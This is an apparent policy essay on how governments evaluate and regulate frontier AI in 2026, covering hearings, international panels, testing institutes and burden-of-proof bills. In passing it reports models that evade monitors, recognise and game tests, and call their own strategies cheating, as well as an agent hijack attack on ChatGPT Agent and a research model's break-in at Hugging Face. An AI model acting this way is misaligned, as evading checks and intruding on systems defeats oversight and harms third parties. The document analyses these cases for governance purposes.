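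When Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and not fully understandable. His answer is accurate as the date of the first sighting, but it would be misleading as a description of models in general, because most written reasoning is still readable enough to be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often plainly described its own strategies as cheating. The evidence about reasoning that a model doesn't write down at all is more worrying, and Astra made a large jump in this kind of reasoning. Hobbhahn also said that nobody has a reliable technical solution, which is well supported.

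Dwyer's "I don't know" deserved a better reception than it got. Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't give a probability of catastrophe, so any precise figure would have been close to made up. Her claim that the percentage doesn't matter is harder to defend, because a regulator would treat a 1% risk very differently from a one-in-a-million risk. Aviation regulators have long insisted on knowing which of the two they face.

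She then said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. No developer has published a case that strong. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to. Menin might have learned more by asking whether OpenAI had met Dwyer's standard for Astra and who outside the company had checked.

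### Industry, campaigners and alarm

Hawley called the closed meeting of September 2023 "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to Fortune, and objected that it wasn't a real hearing. He worried that the companies would write their own rules. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity. They included a Google vice president, the founder of a security start-up and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up to represent them on safety. The Forum's contribution was *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

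The companies' defenders reply that developers hold most of the evidence, which is a strong argument for hearing from them. Without developers at the September 2026 hearing, the senators got a franker discussion than they would have had with Altman at the table, but nobody could tell the senators what OpenAI had changed. A better answer to industry influence than excluding developers is to have them testify in public, under oath, next to somebody who has seen the same records.

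Campaigners select speakers too. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that all four speakers at Sanders's April panel agreed that prominent warnings were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. An audience at such a panel may not realise that other experts disagree. Sanders could answer that the companies have far more money and meetings, and that the Senate had, in his words, held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

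Sceptics testified at other hearings. In September 2025, for instance, Republicans on a House committee called three witnesses who argued that federal law should override state rules on AI, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), but that debate was about who should regulate. Liu's account of the September 2026 hearing has no witness who argued that the evaluators were exaggerating, and the doubts came from senators who were worried about China. A sceptical witness would have been useful, because weak tests can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Such a witness could have pointed out that testers build many scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and asked how often it happens in ordinary work.

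New York's state senate tried a more deliberate mix of witnesses at a hearing in January 2026. Senator Gonzalez's *Hearing Report* (2026), published four months later, describes separate panels for unions, industry, businesses that use AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and community groups. Panels like these can each present a prepared position without debating the others, but readers can at least see which groups were missing.

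### Whether any of this changes minds

The order of events in 2026 suggests that lawmakers often hold hearings after they have made up their minds. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his proposed ban on 3 September, which was 13 days before his briefing. He unveiled the bill a week after the briefing, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Hawley announced his liability bill the day before his hearing on liability, and Menin called New York's hearing to weigh bills she had already proposed. These sessions may have won over colleagues or improved the details, but they can't have given the lawmakers the idea for their bills.

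Incidents seem to have moved lawmakers more. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that bills for emergency shutdowns and outside audits had been proposed by 23 July, long before the Senate heard from Painter. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws say that reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies had thrown the issue "into sharp relief". An incident is easier to grasp than a confidence interval, but it is a poor guide to how often such things happen, which testing is supposed to show.

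Campaigners themselves give more optimistic accounts of briefings. Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians and found very few of them up to date on AI or its risks. By that December, over 100 had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is decent evidence that many legislators will listen and sign. It is weaker evidence of what the briefings changed, because politicians who accept such a meeting are probably already more worried than their colleagues, and signing a statement commits them to little.

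Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Many said they felt underprepared and not informed enough to make decisions about AI.

In an experiment on child and family policy rather than AI, Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned some congressional offices to get help from researchers. Their results, published in 2021, showed that those offices valued research more than the others did and used it more in the bills they introduced. The help was sustained contact with people who could answer an office's particular questions, so the result is stronger evidence for working with staff than for a single hour with a Nobel laureate.

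Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied more than 74,000 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outside witnesses and which ones they choose. They also found that some kinds of witness provide much more analysis than others. A chair who wants to know how far to trust a safety test would probably do best to hear from two people who have run one and disagree about the result.

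Even a well-informed committee may not act. On 29 September, after the closed briefing and a summer of incidents, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

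## Scientific advice and testing expertise inside government

A senator who doubts a witness's account of a safety test can call another witness, but has no way to repeat the test. Governments have two ways to learn about AI systems that last longer than a hearing. They can ask scientists to read and summarise the research, or they can employ people to test the models themselves. Officials can learn from a summary that tests before release are often unreliable, but to find out whether a particular company's test of a particular model was reliable, they need someone who has run such tests and can get access to the model.

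### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 30 people write it, and over 100 experts contribute.

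Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one panel member. The countries included China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

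The nominees only advise, and the writers decide what goes in. A government can object to a sentence but can't remove it. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. That gives them a stake in the findings, but each full round of climate assessment takes more than five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They know the subject well and have an interest in what the report says, so it matters that they couldn't overrule the writers either. The UK government's published procedures also require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

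The writers make no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for countries with very different politics to take part, but it leaves officials to work out what rule, if any, a finding supports.

### What the 2026 edition says about testing

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Tests often make a model look more useful than it is, because real work is messier than a test, and they can also miss dangers.

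They trace the gap to several causes. Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't help in practice. Good scores also fail to carry over into use. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some answers that were ambiguous or clinically unsafe. And testers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system.

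The 2026 edition adds that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct" since January 2025, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities could go undetected. They don't estimate how often this happens, and nobody else has a good estimate.

These problems contribute to the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act on weak evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, people may get hurt in the meantime.

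A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Three months later, METR concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, though not keep a large one going. The two judgements are compatible, because people could still have shut down a small deployment. But an official who had read only the first would have been poorly prepared for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, a sensible way to reduce the delay.

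### Panels at the UN and in the EU

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body in 2025. It must produce a report every year, and its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on, and publish, how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

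The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out in July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. A fuller report is due before their next meeting, in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans short briefs on urgent topics in between.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is blunter about testing than Bengio's other report. It finds that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, so confidence in safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It also states that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology. It cites a 2024 article for this last claim, which may miss some recent hiring, but the claim is broadly plausible.

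The panel also describes the evidence dilemma a little differently. In its summary, the danger is that evidence will arrive too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues also stress the opposite danger, that policymakers will act too early and get stuck with a bad rule. A reader who sees only the UN version could easily conclude that the dilemma has an obvious answer.

The two reports aren't independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both. When the reports agree, an official shouldn't count that as two separate confirmations. The UN panel's members endorse their report only in broad terms, so readers can't tell who doubted which finding.

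The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. In 2025 the European Commission invited applications for its 60 places. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on testing methods and on which models pose the greatest risks. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information or examine the model.

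An alert requires only a reason for suspicion and is meant to get better evidence. This is a good way to handle the evidence dilemma, because the experts don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone is allowed to examine it. But an alert is useful only if the Office has people who can investigate.

### Three bodies that test models

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in 2023. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions now have such bodies. The British, American and European bodies differ in almost every respect that matters for judging a test.

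| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre in the Commerce Department | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with an acting head | More than 140 planned in 2024, most of them not testers |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with testing |
| Power to compel developers | None | None of its own | Can demand information and access, and restrict or recall a model |
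| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement with five developers | By law, since August 2026 |
| Publications | Methods, software and many results | Has stopped publishing its evaluations | Mainly rules and guidance |

The UK institute (AISI) has the strongest public record of testing, including the cyber ranges that OpenAI's latest models defeated. But it depends on developers' consent, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test models before release. Access has improved a great deal since then, partly because AISI finds flaws that developers want to know about.

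AISI is also part of a government department, and ministers can change its priorities. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Officials who want to know whether a model treats loan applicants fairly therefore need another source of advice.

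The EU AI Office, by contrast, can insist on seeing a model, but the Commission had to build most of its testing capacity after the law was in place. When the Commission organised the Office in 2024, only one of its five units dealt with AI safety, while others worked on areas such as innovation and robotics. In 2025 it advertised contracts for help assessing risks such as loss of control and chemical and biological weapons.

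It is reasonable for a government to buy testing expertise, since the best testers may not want to be civil servants, but it has to know enough to notice poor work. British nuclear regulators expect a plant operator that relies on contractors to be an "intelligent customer", with its own staff who can specify the work, supervise it and review the results. The AI Office needs the same ability, whether the work comes from a contractor or from the developer it is checking.

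### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to act as the industry's main contact in government. It would test models for risks to national security, assess foreign systems, and oppose what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. Its remit changed less than the loss of the word "safety" suggests, because the centre went on testing for dangerous abilities. It later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI too.

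In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI's other protections made each flaw look harmless by itself. But when CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, they could take control of the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one working day. An expert who only read OpenAI's documents would probably not have found this attack.

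Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still evaluates advanced models, and it has a role in the government's framework for testing them before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that the White House decided not to publish that framework.

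The leadership changes have probably done more harm than the name changes. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. During those months, the centre had to prepare for models that could break into well-defended networks.

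The centre's budget is also very small for the job. Buying the 50 unpublished software flaws for EquiStamp's harder hacking test would take between a quarter and a half of its annual budget.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

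An Associated Press story of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), cites two former government officials who said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

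Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both are possible. The centre was never strictly independent of the president, since the commerce secretary is a member of the cabinet. Test results are also of little use if they don't reach the people who make decisions.

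The story contains no example of anyone changing a finding. But the centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outside experts can't compare the centre's results with other people's to spot errors, and they have to trust an arrangement that the government has barely explained. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because there may be no written record of who can give the testers instructions.

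AI testing can be usefully compared to American car regulation, where government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and publish it, so that a buyer or a rival manufacturer can question the result. Some AI results do need to stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power station, but testers should remove those details rather than publish nothing.

### When an agency has a result it can't judge

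When the panel's report came out, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Drug regulators can approve a medicine that nobody fully understands if they understand the trials, so his statement is too strong if taken literally. Understanding the tests may similarly be enough for AI, which raises the question of what an agency needs to understand a test.

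Suppose a developer sends an agency an accurate one-page report showing that its new model solved 12 out of 100 hacking tasks, when the agreed threshold for extra protection is 50. An agency with no testers can compare the score with the threshold and tell the minister that the model is well below it.

A tester would ask to see the 88 failures. Suppose that in 40 of them, the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. With a larger token budget, it might have solved all 40 and scored 52, which is over the threshold. The original score therefore doesn't establish whether the model needs extra protection.

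Running those 40 tasks again might settle the matter. It would cost about $3,400, assuming each task costs about $85, the cost of a long run on AISI's cyber ranges with one of Anthropic's models. Almost any agency could afford that. The agency without testers mainly lacks a right to use the model and somebody who knows that token budgets matter.

An agency can have a test result and describe it accurately without understanding it. A reasonable standard is that the agency understands a test if it knows what could make the result misleading and can find out whether that has happened. It doesn't need to know how the model works inside. Not every official needs this expertise, as long as someone in the agency has it and the person making the decision will hear their doubts.

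An agency needs both technical expertise and access to developers' documents and systems. If the agency without testers received all 88 transcripts, it would probably ask an AI model to summarise them and have no good way to check the summary. AISI's staff would know exactly which 40 tasks to repeat, but a developer could refuse to let them. An agency with both expertise and access could still fail if its managers removed the awkward finding before the minister saw it. Similarly, the alarming simulator test of the Boeing 737 MAX apparently never reached the regulator.

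Bengio and colleagues write that governments and companies partly rely on evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, even though it can be hard to judge whether those evaluations are valid. They also know of no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Sometimes the experts can't judge the result either. METR, for example, didn't trust any of its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An agency that told its minister "we can't tell" would have understood that test better than one that passed on a single figure. But the minister would still have to decide what to do, and disagreement about that decision is as much about policy as about science.

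### How much evidence to require before acting

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do. Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy became common around this time, and people disagreed about whether those making them wanted better rules or an excuse to avoid regulation.

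Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues made the best-known case for evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. The article argues that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to reveal more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The article doesn't argue that governments should do nothing until the evidence is strong, although readers sometimes take this side of the debate to mean that.

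A few months earlier, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, though they call evidence irreplaceable. Evidence is easier to collect for harms that have happened before and that researchers can readily measure, and companies choose much of what they disclose. A standard that sounds neutral can therefore favour the companies and make unfamiliar dangers easier to neglect.

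They also compare calls for more evidence on AI risks to the tobacco companies' calls for more research in the 1960s, which were a way to delay regulation. Fossil fuel companies did much the same in the 1980s. The comparison is fair as a warning about motives. But by the 1960s scientists had good evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence for some of the worst AI risks is thin, so someone who asks for more may be right that it's missing.

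Casper and his co-authors also want regulators to use evidence. They list 15 goals for regulation that would mostly help governments find and study risks, such as registering models, requiring outside assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Much of this overlaps with what Bommasani's group wants. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the evidence dilemma without trying to resolve it.

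The harder disagreement is over how likely a disaster must be to justify costly measures, such as refusing to let a company release a model. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of model will eventually cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion, and that a rule costing $20 billion would prevent it. Without the rule, the expected loss is $100 billion. If the only choice is to adopt the rule now or never, they should adopt it, even though there's a 90% chance that it is unnecessary. The rule would be worth its cost at any probability above 2%, but officials who required proof that the danger was more likely than not would reject it.

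But they can also wait. Suppose a year of research would settle whether the danger is real and, if it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of happening during that year. The expected loss from waiting is 10% of 10% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. The 10% chance that they will need the rule after all adds $2 billion. Waiting then costs $12 billion and acting at once costs $20 billion, so it's better to wait. If the chance of a disaster during the year is 25%, waiting costs $27 billion and it's better to act.

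This all assumes somebody does the research. Otherwise, officials will know no more after a year than before, and they'll have run the risk for nothing. This is the strongest reason to adopt evidence-gathering rules early, and it holds whether or not one finds the catastrophic scenarios likely. The calculation is much less useful for the expensive measures, because the 10% and the $1,000 billion would both be guesses for an unprecedented disaster.

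Some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and they show why people worry about premature regulation. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by having it use more computing power each time it answers, which may make those thresholds less effective. It was reasonable for lawmakers to choose a measure they could check, but they now have to revise it, and legislation usually takes much longer than training a new model.

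Gathering evidence also creates work for companies, which have to write the reports, and an agency without experts may collect thousands of pages that it can't interpret. Bengio and colleagues think recent disclosure and incident-reporting rules may give policymakers more relevant information, but consider the rules' practical value uncertain because they're so new.

In California, the demand for evidence delayed regulation but didn't prevent it. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and Bommasani was one of the lead writers of their report. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

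## What the law asks developers to show

The law that Newsom signed doesn't require a developer to show that its model is safe, whereas drug law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

### Who carries the doubt

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety data poor and kept asking for more. She didn't have to show that the drug was dangerous. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad traced severe birth defects to thalidomide. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

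A *burden of proof* determines who has to produce the evidence, how strong it has to be, and what happens if it falls short. A drug maker can't sell a drug without strong evidence that the drug is safe. A toaster maker can sell first, and officials who want a recall have to show that the toaster is dangerous.

For frontier AI, the most important legal question is who has the burden of proof, because the evidence nearly always falls short. Nobody can show that a leading model will cause a disaster, or show to a high standard that it is safe. The model therefore stays unreleased if the developer must prove it safe, but can be sold if the government must prove it dangerous.

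A law can require a developer to show that a model is safe before training it, before using it internally, or before releasing it. A rule that applied only before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model that broke into Hugging Face. A rule that applied before training would have covered it, but OpenAI would have had to prove the safety of a model that didn't exist yet. It could only have argued from earlier models and from its plans for containing the new one.

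### Laws and orders already made

The European Union comes closest to putting the burden on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. Developers who sign the code of practice also promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to go ahead only if the model meets that standard, and to send the AI Office a report. They must normally use outside evaluators, but are excused if they can't find qualified ones.

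The code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for errors in test results, including the chance that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. But the developer chooses the margin, sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to examine a model, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. To order a developer to reduce a risk, though, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern", so much of the burden of proof shifts to the Commission once the model is on the market. The delays to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other rules, such as those for AI used in hiring.

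California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The law requires developers to describe their tests honestly but sets no pass mark, so compliance hardly depends on whether the tests work, and a developer with a weak framework can comply fully.

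New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Someone would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable on the available evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

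The federal government has no statute of this kind. An executive order asks companies to give the government their models for testing for up to 30 days before full release, but taking part is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The White House hasn't published the framework, so developers can't look up what they have to show.

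### The bills in Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have made large developers hire licensed outside organisations to audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the draft's plan to override state laws. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the shorter bill the strongest proposal Congress has produced on the risks of frontier AI.

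Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rules that would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion of spending on AI and over $50 million of revenue in three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an outsider check each year that they follow it. At $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, a developer would need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. King compares the annual check to confirming that a student answered the essay question, and the verifier's job to judging the student's argument.

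Under the bill, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If a model would bring $30 billion of benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 3%. An OpenAI representative told New York's city council in October that even 1% was not remotely acceptable. The bill counts $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, so on a plain reading the same model could pass even if it were certain to cause that much damage. The test also depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

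Elsewhere, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assumes that good methods exist. It lets an official license a verifier only after finding that every element of the verifier's plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the verifier assesses reach the required level of safety. An official who applied this standard literally might license nobody, but a looser reading would mean approving methods that evaluators themselves distrust. The bill does allow for progress by requiring the official to revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

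Trahan's summary mentions no duty for developers to wait for a favourable opinion before release. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, which would be harder to meet with weaker tests.

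Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, goes further in the same direction. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the companies they evaluate, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the government would have to convince a court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic calls the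 proposals sensible but has promised to rewrite the part about overriding state laws.

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran took a different approach in their AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This approach requires a working switch and someone who knows when to use it, but no test that predicts what a model will do.

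The bill's details are less convincing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that description is right, a new system would be exempt for its first year. The bill also excludes systems that companies don't offer to others, and incidents during "structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It might not have applied to that incident, which prompted it, because the break-in began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

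Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. As introduced in 2025, their bill bars developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in the testing programme, but it does not require them to pass the tests.

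| Measure | What the developer must do | If the evidence is inconclusive | Reliance on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Assess the risks and judge them acceptable | The developer should hold back, but officials need serious concerns to order changes | High, with a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Release goes ahead | Low |
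| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reports | Release goes ahead | Low |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, officially | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest hire a licensed verifier | Release goes ahead | High |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Keep a working off switch | Release goes ahead | Low |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Take part in federal tests | Release goes ahead | Moderate |
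| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Let registered evaluators in | Release goes ahead | High |

None of the bills is close to passing. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as the title of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) suggests. That month, Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary, but not the text, of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws. The same day, three House members released an outline for another safety bill, announced in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will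 lapse, though Lieu will then be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Models below the threshold

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is awkward for California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which both start above that number.

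backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes later stages of training as well as the first, so counting only the first stage can't explain this. A commenter on the post guesses that the company's largest models are still above the line, so Anthropic probably remains a "frontier developer". But many of the duties apply to individual frontier models, so a strong model below the line would avoid them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also apply only to frontier models.

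King had already objected that the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. He suggests letting them lower it too, or also covering any model that scores high enough on respected benchmarks. Benchmarks track ability more closely, but models can saturate them or deliberately fail them. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

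### "Nobody can show it's safe, so wait"

OpenAI's leaders have drawn different conclusions from the weakness of current evidence. In June, Altman urged Congress not to require federal approval before release. In October, the company's representative told New York's council that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits and not cross them until they understand and monitor their models better. These positions are compatible if companies judge the evidence for their own models' safety, but an outsider might reasonably want someone else to judge it.

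The argument for making developers wait has four premises:

1. Frontier systems could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can show that a particular new system won't.
3. Anyone who creates a grave risk for others should show that it is acceptable before going ahead.
4. Waiting would give researchers time to learn how to show it.

Johnson calls fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated, and Trump has called them a hoax. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these bills describe. But OpenAI judged that its own Astra models met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, so at least one developer also sees a danger.

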